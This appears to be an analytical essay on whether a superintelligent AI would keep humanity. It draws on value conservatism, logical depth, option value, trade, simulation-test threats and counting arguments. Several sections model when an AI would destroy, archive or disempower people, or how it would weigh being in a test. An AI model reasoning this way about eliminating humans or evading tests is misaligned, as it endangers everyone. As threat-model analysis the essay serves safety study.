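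An AI with a goal like this could still be an optimiser, because it would search for the history with the highest score. Philosophers do something similar when they try to fit Cohen's examples into consequentialism, the family of views on which the right act depends on how good its consequences are. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that a consequentialist can explain many of the examples by treating historical significance as a source of value. But it also acknowledges the intuition that we have stronger reason to preserve some valuable things than to create more of them.

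Even a small bonus for existing things can greatly change the result of the drive calculation. Suppose the scores for the 20-bit drive are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the owner adds one point to the stranger's files because they are already there. The best of the other configurations will almost certainly score very close to 100, so the files survive if their own score is above about 99. This has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening, compared with about one in a million without the bonus. A bonus of 20 points would raise the chance to about 1 in 5.

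A larger drive would hardly reduce these chances, because the best alternative is already close to the maximum score. But this holds only if scores have a maximum. If a more capable AI could keep finding alternatives with much higher scores, a fixed bonus would protect the files less and less.

### Is it only status quo bias?

A critic could say that this argument makes the familiar mistake of preferring things simply because we are used to them. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that people often do this. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each student either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then let them swap. About half should have wanted the other gift, but about 90% kept what they had.

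Bostrom and Ord also cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep their current combination of price and reliability, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. But among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord accept that emotional attachment might explain people's choices about the mugs, but think it a less likely explanation for their choices about electricity.

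Their reversal test is meant to detect this bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would be bad, they should explain why the present level can't be improved on. For instance, many people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence also think it would be bad to lower it. They need a reason to think that humans happen to have about the right amount.

The test rests on a kind of counting argument. A quantity such as intelligence can take a wide range of values, and few of them are local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of them, so without a further reason, a preference for the present level looks like bias.

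The test also applies to replacing humanity. A follower of Cohen can object to replacing everyone on Earth with slightly happier people, and also to replacing them with slightly less happy ones, without believing that humans are exactly as happy as they should be. On this view, both changes are bad because they would get rid of the people who are here. The objection would be just as strong if those people were a little happier or sadder than they are.

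Bostrom and Ord accept answers of this general kind. They agree, for example, that the United States might be right to keep its customary units even though the metric system is better, because the burden of switching could be too great. They also mention that the value of a situation might depend on how it came about, but mostly set this possibility aside. Cohen's view relies on a possibility of this kind, so the test is grounds for asking Cohen for a reason, but it doesn't refute the one he gives.

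Cohen's own reply, according to Nebel, was that Bostrom and Ord were discussing beliefs about how good consequences are, while he was opposing the idea that only consequences matter. Nebel thinks this is not enough to escape the test, because someone can deny that only consequences matter and still think the world goes better, in one respect, when people treat valuable things properly. He thinks Cohen's principle does better when it meets the test directly, by giving people a reason to prefer what exists. He calls this a partial rescue because stronger reasons may still outweigh that one.

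Bostrom and Ord have a second test, meant to answer transition costs and similar replies. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep them as they are. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been good even if there had never been a poison.

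This is a strong argument for improving people, but it doesn't show that replacing them would be good, because the inhabitants of the poisoned city remain the same people. Pugh and colleagues make a similar distinction with a married couple, Charles and Charlotte. Charlotte can love Charles and hope that a drug will cure his pathological envy, but hoping to swap him for a less envious husband would be disloyal.

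The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that people are known to be irrationally attached to the status quo, and that Cohen's principle turns this attachment into a theory. One of Nebel's examples suggests that the principle doesn't favor the status quo in every case. A genie offers to switch the United Kingdom to driving on the right, without accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would see no reason for Parliament to refuse, and Cohen's principle provides none if driving on the left has no value of its own. The example doesn't show that the principle is true, and Nebel says he hasn't given a new argument for it.

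Whether an AI's preference for existing things would last matters more for predicting its behavior than whether the preference is justified. Nebel argues that if reasons come only from an agent's own preferences, there is no good basis for calling this one irrational. More information wouldn't always remove it, because people can show the bias even when they know as much about the alternatives as about what they have. Caring about what exists now is also no more arbitrary than caring about what happens to oneself. If Nebel is right, a superintelligence that started out with such a preference would not necessarily lose it by becoming better informed.

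### What happens after a replacement

It is harder to say exactly how the bonus for existing things should work. In a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the rule as follows. An agent should replace *x* with *y* only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x),$$

where *x* and *y* stand for how valuable each thing is in itself, and Δ(*x*) is the extra value that *x* has as the particular thing it is. The trouble is that once *y* exists, it has a bonus too.

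Suppose three towns are worth 100, 115 and 130, and whichever town exists gets a bonus of 20. An AI that starts with the first town should not replace it with the second, which is only 15 better, but should replace it with the third, which is 30 better. If the AI builds the second town by mistake, it should then keep it, because the third is only 15 better than the second. By its own values, it no longer has any reason to correct the mistake.

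The bonus would therefore protect people only if the AI valued existing things before it replaced them. An AI that acquired this value afterwards would want to keep its own factories because they exist, as it might once have kept cities, and there may be little of the human world left for it to preserve.

Bader also asks what the rule implies about bad things that exist. If good things get a bonus for existing, perhaps bad things should get an extra penalty. But then an agent could replace a bad situation with a slightly worse one to escape the penalty. The new situation would get the same penalty once it existed, so the agent could make the same trade again. Each trade would look like an improvement, yet the agent could end up in a much worse situation than the first. If there is no such penalty, Cohen's followers need to explain why existence counts in favour of good things but not against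 bad ones.

Bader doubts that giving existing things extra value can capture the idea that they are irreplaceable. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status that others must respect. Nesov's aim of non-coercion fits this suggestion well. An AI that followed it strictly would leave clearing the old town off its list of options, rather than subtract 20 points for clearing it and then check whether the new town was good enough to make up for the loss. This would protect people however attractive the alternatives were, but it requires a firmer commitment than a mild fondness for existing things.

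### Whose values these are

The examples show that an agent can coherently value things because they exist, and that people often do, but they don't show that an AI would. That someone finds it obvious Michelangelo should spare David is evidence about human values, and Cohen was trying to describe and defend a human attitude, not to predict how machines would behave.

Personal value is especially hard to carry over to an AI. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* says that people can prefer humans "just because we are" human, and need no further justification. An AI isn't human, so the same kind of loyalty might lead it to put other AIs first.

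An AI might still have a personal tie to humanity through a shared past. Pugh and colleagues think shared history explains much of the force of Cohen's examples. Suppose Michelangelo had made Eve without harming David, then immediately thought of a better statue that required destroying her. They find the loss of Eve much easier to accept than the loss of David, because people have admired David for centuries and nobody has any history with Eve. An AI that grew out of human civilisation would have a history with it, but it would also have to care about that history, and it might not, just as many people feel no affection for the place where they grew up.

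Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more psychological explanation. People become attached to things in their lives, and breaking these attachments hurts, which is a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. This explanation works well for a museum deciding whether to sell a much-loved painting. It applies less well to an AI with no attachments of its own, which would have this reason only if it cared about people's pain. Even an AI that did care might find that the pain would end if the attached people died along with everything they loved.

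An AI could in principle recognise particular value, because this value doesn't depend on belonging to the same group. But on Cohen's view, only things that are already valuable have it. An AI that saw no value in people could regard them as Parliament might regard driving on the left, as an existing arrangement it could change without losing anything. A history-based goal also doesn't have to be about people. An AI could be devoted to preserving the Earth's original rocks, or the first computer it ran on, and clear away a city to protect either.

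In the discussion under Nesov's essay, one reader suggested that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to turn the biosphere into computing hardware. Nesov conceded that minimal alignment is "a necessary premise" of his argument, meaning that the AI must care about humanity at least enough not to let it die out when saving it would take very few resources. He offers some reasons to expect this, including that companies train AI systems on human writing, but he doesn't claim that every superintelligence would care.

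Another reader doubted that learning from humans would help, given how people have treated indigenous peoples and the species they drove to extinction. Someone else replied that people do make some effort to preserve endangered species, as well as historically significant objects that are no longer useful. The first reader agreed, but said that humans wouldn't get to choose what their continued existence would be like. Both were right about how people have behaved, so an AI that copied human attitudes to existing things could have learned either to preserve them or to destroy them.

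Even an AI that cared about humanity's past might not preserve the people who are alive now. Nesov is mainly concerned with what he calls the future of humanity, which includes all the later minds and developments that originate in modern human civilisation. Because what counts is where the minds came from, the distant future of humanity might contain no biological humans. He accepts that rebooting humanity from genetic data and archives would also count, even though everyone alive today would die. For anyone who accepts Cohen's idea of particular value, the people in the restarted civilisation may be well worth having, but they would not replace those who died, just as Job's later children did not replace his first.

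## The case that existing things are useful to almost any goal

An AI that didn't value people for their own sake might still keep them if they were useful. The new owner of the stranger's drive might care nothing for the stranger but keep a file that makes the printer work. Philosophers call a thing's usefulness toward a goal an instrumental reason to keep it. Some instrumental reasons would apply to AIs with very different goals. One AI might want paperclips and another digits of pi, but both would do better with more knowledge and fewer enemies.

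These reasons don't require an AI to care about humanity, so they avoid the weak point in Nesov's argument. But the owner will delete the printer file after finding a better one, and would be just as happy with a copy.

### Information that took a long time to produce

An AI might be foolish to destroy the human world, because it took billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of history to produce and would be hard to make again. But age alone doesn't make a thing hard to replace. A very old rock may have stayed the same for nearly all its existence, so a computer might be able to simulate its whole history quickly.

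Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a better measure, called logical depth. In the simplest version, given in *Organized Complexity* (2016), an object's logical depth is the running time of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of the object.

Consider three files of a million digits each. The first contains only zeros. A very short program can print it quickly, so the file is shallow. The second records rolls of a ten-sided die. It has no pattern, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole file. That program only has to print out the digits it contains, so this file is shallow too. The third contains the second million digits of pi. A short program can produce it, but has to calculate the digits first, which takes much longer. This file may be deep, although Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that nobody has proved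 it.

The full definition covers other programs as well, because one that is only slightly longer than the shortest might run much faster. Imagine monkeys typing programs at random. Let *P(x)* be the probability that a program typed in this way produces *x* and then stops, and let *P*<sub>t</sub>*(x)* be the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if

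$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

With 20 bits of confidence, the quick programs account for less than about a millionth of the total probability, so someone who finds *x* can be fairly sure that it took at least *t* steps to produce.

Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) explains that depth obeys a slow growth law, which means that a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. For example, if somebody adds a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrients, the flask will soon be full of bacteria, but if nobody does, life would have to originate again.

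So if the human world is deep, a superintelligence that had lost every trace of it could not quickly make something equally deep from simple ingredients. Cleverness wouldn't help much, because the definition of depth already accounts for every shortcut a computer could use, including ones that humans haven't discovered.

However, the AI would be very unlikely to lose every trace. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can outside a hotel. It was so unlikely to exist without a civilisation to make it that he thought it probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as that civilisation. Asked about the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said it was deeper than the pull-tab, but maybe not by much. By this measure, an AI could flatten every city on Earth and lose very little depth, as long as it kept some litter or its own computer chips.

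The AI would lose detail. Bennett says that genomes contain many "frozen accidents", which are results of evolution that could just as well have been different. Languages contain them too. If different accidents had happened, the human world might be just as deep, but nobody would speak Portuguese. An AI could simulate evolution from the beginning and eventually get a civilisation, but almost certainly not this one. To learn the Portuguese word for bread, it would still need a record from our world.

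But an AI may need only a record. A copy has almost the same depth as the original, and a good copy also preserves the accidents. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), predicts that a superintelligence interested in humans would scan everybody, vaporise the originals and experiment on simulations. Nobody knows how detailed such a scan could be or how hard it would be to make, so at first an AI might find it easier to keep the originals. Once scanning became easy, the value of the information would be a reason to keep an archive, and perhaps to run some people as software, but not to keep the originals alive.

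### Waiting before doing something irreversible

An AI might not know in advance what it will want from the human world. Chakrabarti (2025) gives this as one of several reasons in a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. The letter updates one from 2023 by James D. Miller and others. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and might discover a use for humans. If it had already destroyed them, bringing them back might take more resources than keeping them would have.

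Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it irreversibly. They found that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop the land now, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Suppose an AI could clear away the human world and build factories that produce 10 units of whatever it wants in the first period and 50 in the second. There is a 20% chance that keeping people would be worth 200 units in the second period and an 80% chance that it would be worth nothing. The AI will learn which at the end of the first period.

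If it destroys the human world immediately, it gets 10 + 50 = 60 units. If it commits itself to keeping people for both periods, it can expect 0.2 × 200 = 40. But if it waits and then decides, it can expect

$$0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 50 = 80.$$

Waiting is the best choice because the AI expects to learn more about whether people are useful, even though destroying them would be better than promising to keep them permanently. If the AI expected to learn nothing during the first period, it would get only 50 units by waiting, because it would still think people were probably useless and would replace them with factories in the second period.

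More generally, if *p* is the chance that people turn out to be useful, waiting is worth 50 + 150*p* units.

| Chance that people turn out to be useful | Destroy now | Wait, then decide |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 60 | 80 |
| 10% | 60 | 65 |
| 5% | 60 | 57.5 |
| 1% | 60 | 51.5 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance that people will prove useful falls below 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. A superintelligence might quickly conclude that the chance is that low, because it would be good at working out what people could do for it. If it instead became almost certain that people were useful, it would have little need to keep its options open, but it would keep people anyway.

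Even when option value favours waiting, it may only delay humanity's destruction. In the first row of the table, the AI spares humanity for one period and then has an 80% chance of destroying it. Option value would protect people for longer only if the AI had something new to find out in each period. This is plausible for an AI that is still learning fast, but less so for one that has already learned most of what it wants to know.

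The AI might also find ways to keep its options open that use fewer resources. Chakrabarti asks any AI determined to destroy the Earth's ecosystem to at least keep the ability to restore it. One critic of the 2023 letter points out that nobody needs a billion sloths to conserve the sloth, and suggests that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would be enough. Chakrabarti's best reply is that people whom an AI had wiped out and brought back would be less inclined to trust it, which would matter if it needed their cooperation. Still, option value is a better reason to keep a small reserve, or an archive good enough to restart humanity, than to leave eight billion people where they are.

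### Would a curious AI want people around?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made a more hopeful argument in 2023. He said that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one that wanted to understand the universe, because it would find humanity more interesting than no humanity. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that eliminated people could make only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical to the ones it had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how humanity develops.

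The strongest part of this argument is that keeping the world lets an AI see what happens next, which an archive can't show. For example, a perfect scan of the world in 1400 would not include jazz. An AI that wanted to know what people will do in the next thousand years could try to simulate them, but it might get more reliable results by leaving them alone and watching.

Musk said that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that people aren't as interesting as the things an AI could turn them into. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks rocks are the wrong comparison, because the AI would also consider everything else it could make. If identical robots are boring, it could make different ones. He adds that an AI trying to understand where humanity is going would find this easiest if humanity went nowhere.

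Patel suggested a compromise in which humans stay on Earth and a million varieties of robots get their own star systems. This helps Musk's case, because people would only have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with Earth, though even that standard would be hard to meet.

Alexander doubts that being interesting to an AI would be good for people. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he says, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also get bored. Researchers have occasionally set up colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but went back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. After a thousand years of studying human happiness, an AI might decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting.

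The outcome depends on what the AI is curious about. If it is curious only about things that already exist, Alexander suggests, it might ban people from having children, because children would make things more complicated. If it measures interest by how much information is needed to describe something, it might replace people with random noise. Bennett's measure, logical depth, would avoid that mistake, because noise has little of it. But an AI that looked for logical depth would have little reason to prefer a city to a pull-tab.

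Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that there is also a practical difficulty, because nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, for truth or anything else. They mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. They also think a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

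A speculative essay on the forum LessWrong argues that almost any AI would have a reason to be curious, whatever its final goal. Greater intelligence helps with nearly every goal, and an AI becomes more intelligent by finding new patterns in the world. On this view, simulations can't teach it much because they only work out the consequences of what it already knows, and humanity is the richest known source of patterns that the AI didn't create. Even an AI that maximises paperclips should therefore study people, in case something it learns helps it defeat a rival that maximises screwdrivers.

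A reader responded with a version of the argument from the drive, asking how likely it is that a happy and mostly undisturbed human society is the best of all the ways to arrange molecules to produce surprises. The AI might do better with humans forced to be creative, a more obedient species of its own design, or a chaotic machine with nothing alive in it.

The essay's author replies that interfering with people would contaminate the data, much as feeding a language model text written by other language models does. The reply works quite well against forced creativity, because enslaved people would show the AI little about what free people do. It is less convincing against the chaotic machine. The AI could learn new patterns from that too, so it would need some reason to think facts about free humans were more useful than other facts it could gather with the same resources. The author also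 mentions that people sterilise Mars probes to avoid contaminating the planet, but people have not promised to leave Mars alone forever.

If the contamination argument worked, it would favour leaving humans to direct their own affairs, since an AI would learn less from people whose lives it had planned. Musk's version is less ambitious. He told Patel that he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

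### Would people have anything to trade?

A superintelligence could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour it can test 1,000 engineering designs or clean 100 solar panels, while a person can test one design or clean five panels. Cleaning one panel takes the AI as long as testing ten designs, so it would gain by testing one design for a person in return for each panel the person cleans. The person would also gain, because testing a design themselves would take as long as cleaning five panels.

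Trade would give an AI a good reason to keep people, along with much of their economy, while it still depended on human electricians and lorry drivers. But a more capable AI could change whom it trades with. People who expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity argue that it could take humans apart and use their atoms to make a better trading partner. A robot made from the same materials might clean 500 solar panels an hour without needing food or a breathable atmosphere. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those no longer needed for work are kept mostly because people like them. Cows have done better, but partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their atoms into something more useful.

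Plentiful asteroids wouldn't protect people from a completely indifferent AI. It would still harvest the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it used. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, but not because they were useful.

Chakrabarti suggests that an AI should also respect human property because it might want others to respect its own. That makes sense if there are several powerful AIs and none is sure of keeping its power. However, they could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. European powers, for example, signed treaties with each other dividing up Africa, usually without consulting the people who lived there.

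### Who might be watching

An AI with nothing to gain directly from people might still spare them to make a good impression. Chakrabarti warns in a letter that the AI may be in a simulation, built by people who want to see whether it would destroy humanity if it got the chance. An AI that had only ever been in training might reasonably suspect that it was still in training.

Suppose that clearing the Earth would increase the AI's resources from 100 units to 101 if the world is real. If the world is a test, the testers will shut the AI down for doing so, leaving it with nothing. An AI that spares people gets 100 units either way. With a chance *q* that the world is a test, it does better by sparing them if

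$$100 > 101(1-q),$$

which is true whenever *q* is above about 1%.

One critic compares this to religion, since it uses the threat of an unseen judge to control behaviour and the AI can never prove that the judge isn't there. The AI might also imagine testers who shut down any AI that shows mercy. If both kinds of tester were equally likely, the threats would roughly cancel out, but they probably aren't, because people who test AIs generally want to survive. However, a superintelligence might become very good at telling tests from reality, and the threat would stop protecting humans as the AI became confident that nobody was testing it.

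The AI might also worry about meeting powerful aliens who would judge it by how it had treated its makers. Chakrabarti adds that the aliens might have picked up radio signals from Earth, or be watching already, so they could tell whether the humans they met were survivors or replacements. Unlike most reasons for keeping people, then, this one might not be satisfied by a scan or a restarted humanity. But the aliens might be AIs that had got rid of their own makers, and might think no worse of another AI for doing the same. Nobody has any evidence about what such aliens would want, and even kind ones might be satisfied if the AI kept humans in a comfortable reserve.

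A superintelligence might also want to set an example for later AIs. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if it sent other AIs to distant stars, it couldn't supervise them closely, and their goals might drift away from its own. Chakrabarti hopes that it would spare humanity to help establish a norm against destroying one's creators. But sparing humanity wouldn't guarantee that the AIs it created would spare it in turn, because they would need some reason to follow the norm.

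Caution can also give an AI a reason to act against people. Chakrabarti warns that humans may already have built a friendly AI that is hiding, in which case attacking humanity could start a war. But if humans can build one superintelligence, they can probably build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. An AI worried about this might find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next. It could instead take away their advanced computers and guard the chip factories. People might survive that, but they would no longer be free to decide what to build.

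## Whether counting alternatives tells us what an agent will choose

Only about one in a million configurations of the 20-bit drive matched the stranger's files, so the files had about a one in a million chance of surviving. This is a counting argument, which infers that a result is unlikely because it occurs in few of the possibilities.

But agents with goals often produce rare things. Very few arrangements of timber and bricks are houses, yet people who want a house still build one. Likewise, the rarity of Earth configurations that contain a paperclip factory wouldn't stop an AI that wanted paperclips from building one. A rare thing is an unlikely choice only if the agent's goals also have nothing in particular to do with it. The drive calculation guarantees this by giving every configuration a random score. Changing the calculation one assumption at a time shows how much of its result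 comes from the number of configurations and how much from how they are scored.

### How to group the options

Suppose the stranger cares about only 3 of the 20 bits, and the other 17 can take any value. Then 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, of the 1,048,576 configurations keep those 3 bits as they are, so the owner's random favourite has a one in eight chance of keeping them. The chance has risen from about one in a million, although the number of configurations is the same. Human life must take far more than three bits to specify, so one in eight is much too high an estimate for the Earth.

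The result also depends on whether the owner scores configurations or pictures. Suppose a program turns every configuration of the drive into one of ten pictures, and 100 configurations produce the stranger's picture. If the owner gives each configuration a random score, the highest-scoring one produces the stranger's picture about 1 time in 10,500. If the owner instead gives each picture a random score, and doesn't care which bits produce it, the stranger's picture scores highest 1 time in 10.

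Two Earths that differ only in the position of one oxygen molecule would probably count as the same outcome under an AI's goals. The human world is an astronomically small share of all possible arrangements of atoms, but the AI would be choosing among the much smaller number of outcomes that differ in ways relevant to its goals. Nobody knows how many of those outcomes there are, or how many have people in them.

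### Which kind of random?

The drive calculation relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works well for a lottery, where each ticket is an obvious unit to count, but badly when there are several reasonable ways to divide up the possibilities.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example in 1889. He imagined a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. He asked how likely a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

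- Pick the two ends of the chord at random, and turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end lands on the third of the circle between the two other corners. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
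- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something evenly, but each uses a different measure (a rule for how much weight each possibility gets). *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, concludes that "random" has no definite meaning until somebody describes how the choice is made, and takes the same view of a "random" goal for a superintelligence.

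An AI with a definite goal will pick its favourite configuration every time, so the one-in-a-million figure describes what someone who knows nothing about its goals should expect. Similarly, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses starting probabilities that represent the uncertainty of the designer or some third party to study when misaligned AIs would cause a catastrophe. It treats the AI's own beliefs as part of what that person is assessing. But designers know something about how they built their AI, so they have no reason to treat all goals as equally likely.

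One reader of the post on counting arguments objected that almost any measure would give friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody deliberately built information about friendliness into it. The author replied that this objection is itself a counting argument, because it treats all the possible measures evenly, and so it has the same problem. The author added that, of all the sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution gives intelligent animals legs quite reliably. Perhaps training could make AIs spare people just as reliably, but we can't tell by counting whether it would.

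Bertrand's paradox doesn't make the human world likely to survive. His three answers are all between a quarter and a half, and someone who gets one in a million from one measure might get one in a billion from another. But some natural measures give much larger numbers. If we count the actions open to an agent instead of the possible arrangements of atoms, preservation looks far more likely, because almost everything one person could do this afternoon would leave Lisbon standing, even though almost no arrangement of Lisbon's atoms is a city. Preservation looks less likely as the agent becomes more capable, because more of its possible actions would destroy the city.

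The reader and the author ended up closer to agreement than they began. The reader treated the count as a starting point and said that almost all the work was in finding out how training changes it. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers actually train AI. The reader also proposed an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who takes the bet acts as if they had some probability in mind, so they are making an estimate even if they refuse to count.

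### When rewriting costs something

The original calculation also let the owner rewrite the drive for nothing. Suppose instead that the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 on which about two thirds of scores fall between −1 and 1. Among *N* independent scores, the highest will be a little below

$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

The best configuration of the 20-bit drive has an expected score of about 4.9, and the best configuration of a 100-bit drive has one of about 11.5. If the stranger's files have an average score of 0, they will usually survive only if the owner's penalty for rewriting the drive is at least that large. A bonus of the same size for the files would have the same effect, because adding 5 points to their score changes the comparison as much as taking 5 points from every alternative.

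| Cost of rewriting, or bonus for the files | Chance the files survive on a 20-bit drive | Chance the files survive on a 100-bit drive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 5 | 55% | 1 in 25 billion |
| 12 | almost certain | 68% |

A fixed penalty or bonus becomes too small as the number of options grows. A bonus of five points gives the files a better than even chance on the small drive but is almost useless on the larger one. On a drive with a million bits, about enough for one small photograph, the files would need a bonus of nearly 1,200 points.

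However, the best score rises much more slowly than the number of options. The 100-bit drive has about a million billion billion times as many configurations as the 20-bit drive, but the bonus needed to protect the files is only a little more than twice as large. An enormous number of alternatives therefore matters less than it might seem, because the agent's choice depends on how much better the best alternative is.

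The work of rewriting may also grow with the amount to rewrite. Rebuilding a continent would take an AI far more work than rebuilding a shed. Suppose a large drive consists of separate 20-bit blocks, and the owner adds up the scores of all the blocks and subtracts 5 points for each block rewritten. Each block then has a 55% chance of surviving, however many blocks the drive has.

Even so, the files may need several blocks at once. If they need ten particular blocks, all ten survive only about 1 time in 400. People similarly need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature at once. An AI might leave most of the Earth alone because changing it is too much trouble, and still change something that people can't live without.

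### Parts of the world that a goal ignores

Suppose the owner now cares only about the first ten bits of the drive, rather than all twenty. Then 1,024 arrangements are tied for best, differing only in the last ten bits. If the owner picked one of these at random, the last ten bits would keep their old values 1 time in 1,024. But if writing a bit takes any effort at all, the last ten bits are certain to keep their old values, because the owner gains nothing by changing them.

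An indifferent agent leaves things alone only if they aren't in its way. The collector of mountain photographs had no opinion about the stranger's files either, but overwrote them to make room for the photographs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when everything competes in this way. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each of which is something people want more of. A person gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot can reach a state *s* only if

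$$C(s) \le 0,$$

where *C* goes up whenever any attribute goes up. This represents a limit on resources, so the robot can't keep raising everything at once. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *b*<sub>i</sub>. They prove that if the robot keeps improving its objective until it settles on a final state *s*\*, then

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

for every attribute *k* that the objective doesn't mention. In other words, everything the person forgot to mention ends up as low as it can go. The proof is short. If a forgotten attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in its objective, so it wouldn't have reached its best state yet.

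The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and the designers want the highest total, but the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Because well-being is hard to measure, the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement.

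Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, variety and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can go below 0. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. If the system continues until variety and well-being fall to 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

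Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the minimum may not be a disaster, because the minimum might not be very low. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome will be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one forgotten attribute must be able to fall far enough. We hardly need this theorem for the human world, because if the forgotten attribute is the number of living people, its minimum is zero, which is already a disaster.

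This is a better argument than the one from the drive, because it doesn't rely on counting configurations. It would apply even if half of all possible Earths had people on them. Its premise is that people use something the AI could put to another purpose, and people do use land, energy and atoms.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that lowering a forgotten attribute takes no resources and never makes the robot's own objective harder to reach. A real website whose community was miserable might lose its users and then its advertisers. An AI could stop well before the minimum if clearing people away would use more resources than it freed, or if the AI still needed people.

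The paper also considers making the robot hold the forgotten attributes at their starting values, so that any progress on a suitable objective also benefits the person who set it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the list of attributes is large and unknown. Another remedy is to let people revise the objective regularly, which the two show can work if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among several that discuss limiting how hard an AI optimises. In the example, switching the system off when all the scores reached 5 would have given the best total available.

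### A short rule for keeping things

Counting goals gives a different result from counting configurations. Suppose each goal is a computer program that specifies how the owner should leave the drive. If the stranger's files have no pattern, a program that spells out their exact contents must be about as long as the files. But a program for leaving every bit as it is can be short, and its length doesn't depend on how much the drive holds.

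A common way to weigh programs is to halve the weight for every extra bit of length, as if each bit were chosen by a coin flip. If the rule for leaving everything alone takes 30 bits, its weight is about one in a billion. Listing the contents of a 100-bit drive takes about 100 bits, so the rule is about a thousand billion billion times more probable than a program that lists exactly those contents. This advantage grows with the size of the drive.

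This removes the most dramatic part of the argument from the drive. An AI wouldn't have to arrive by chance at a goal that describes eight billion people and everything they own. It would only need a goal that refers to whatever is already there. But one in a billion is still a very small chance. There could be up to a billion 30-bit rules, such as setting every bit to 0, reversing every bit or copying the first bit across the whole drive, and most of them would destroy the files.

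A literal rule to keep everything as it is wouldn't be good for people, because it would freeze them in place. To keep people alive, a rule has to let them eat, grow up and change their minds, and it has to specify which changes are acceptable. These requirements make the rule longer, but it could still be much shorter than a full description of the human world, since it can refer to the people who are there without listing them.

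The length of a rule also depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with a one-letter command for "keep", the rule could be much shorter than 30 bits, and in an awkward language it could be much longer. Neth (2022) discusses this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* as a known problem with weighing hypotheses by the length of their programs. One response is that people who start with different languages will come to agree as they collect more data. That helps with predicting the weather, but nobody has any data on the goals of superintelligences.

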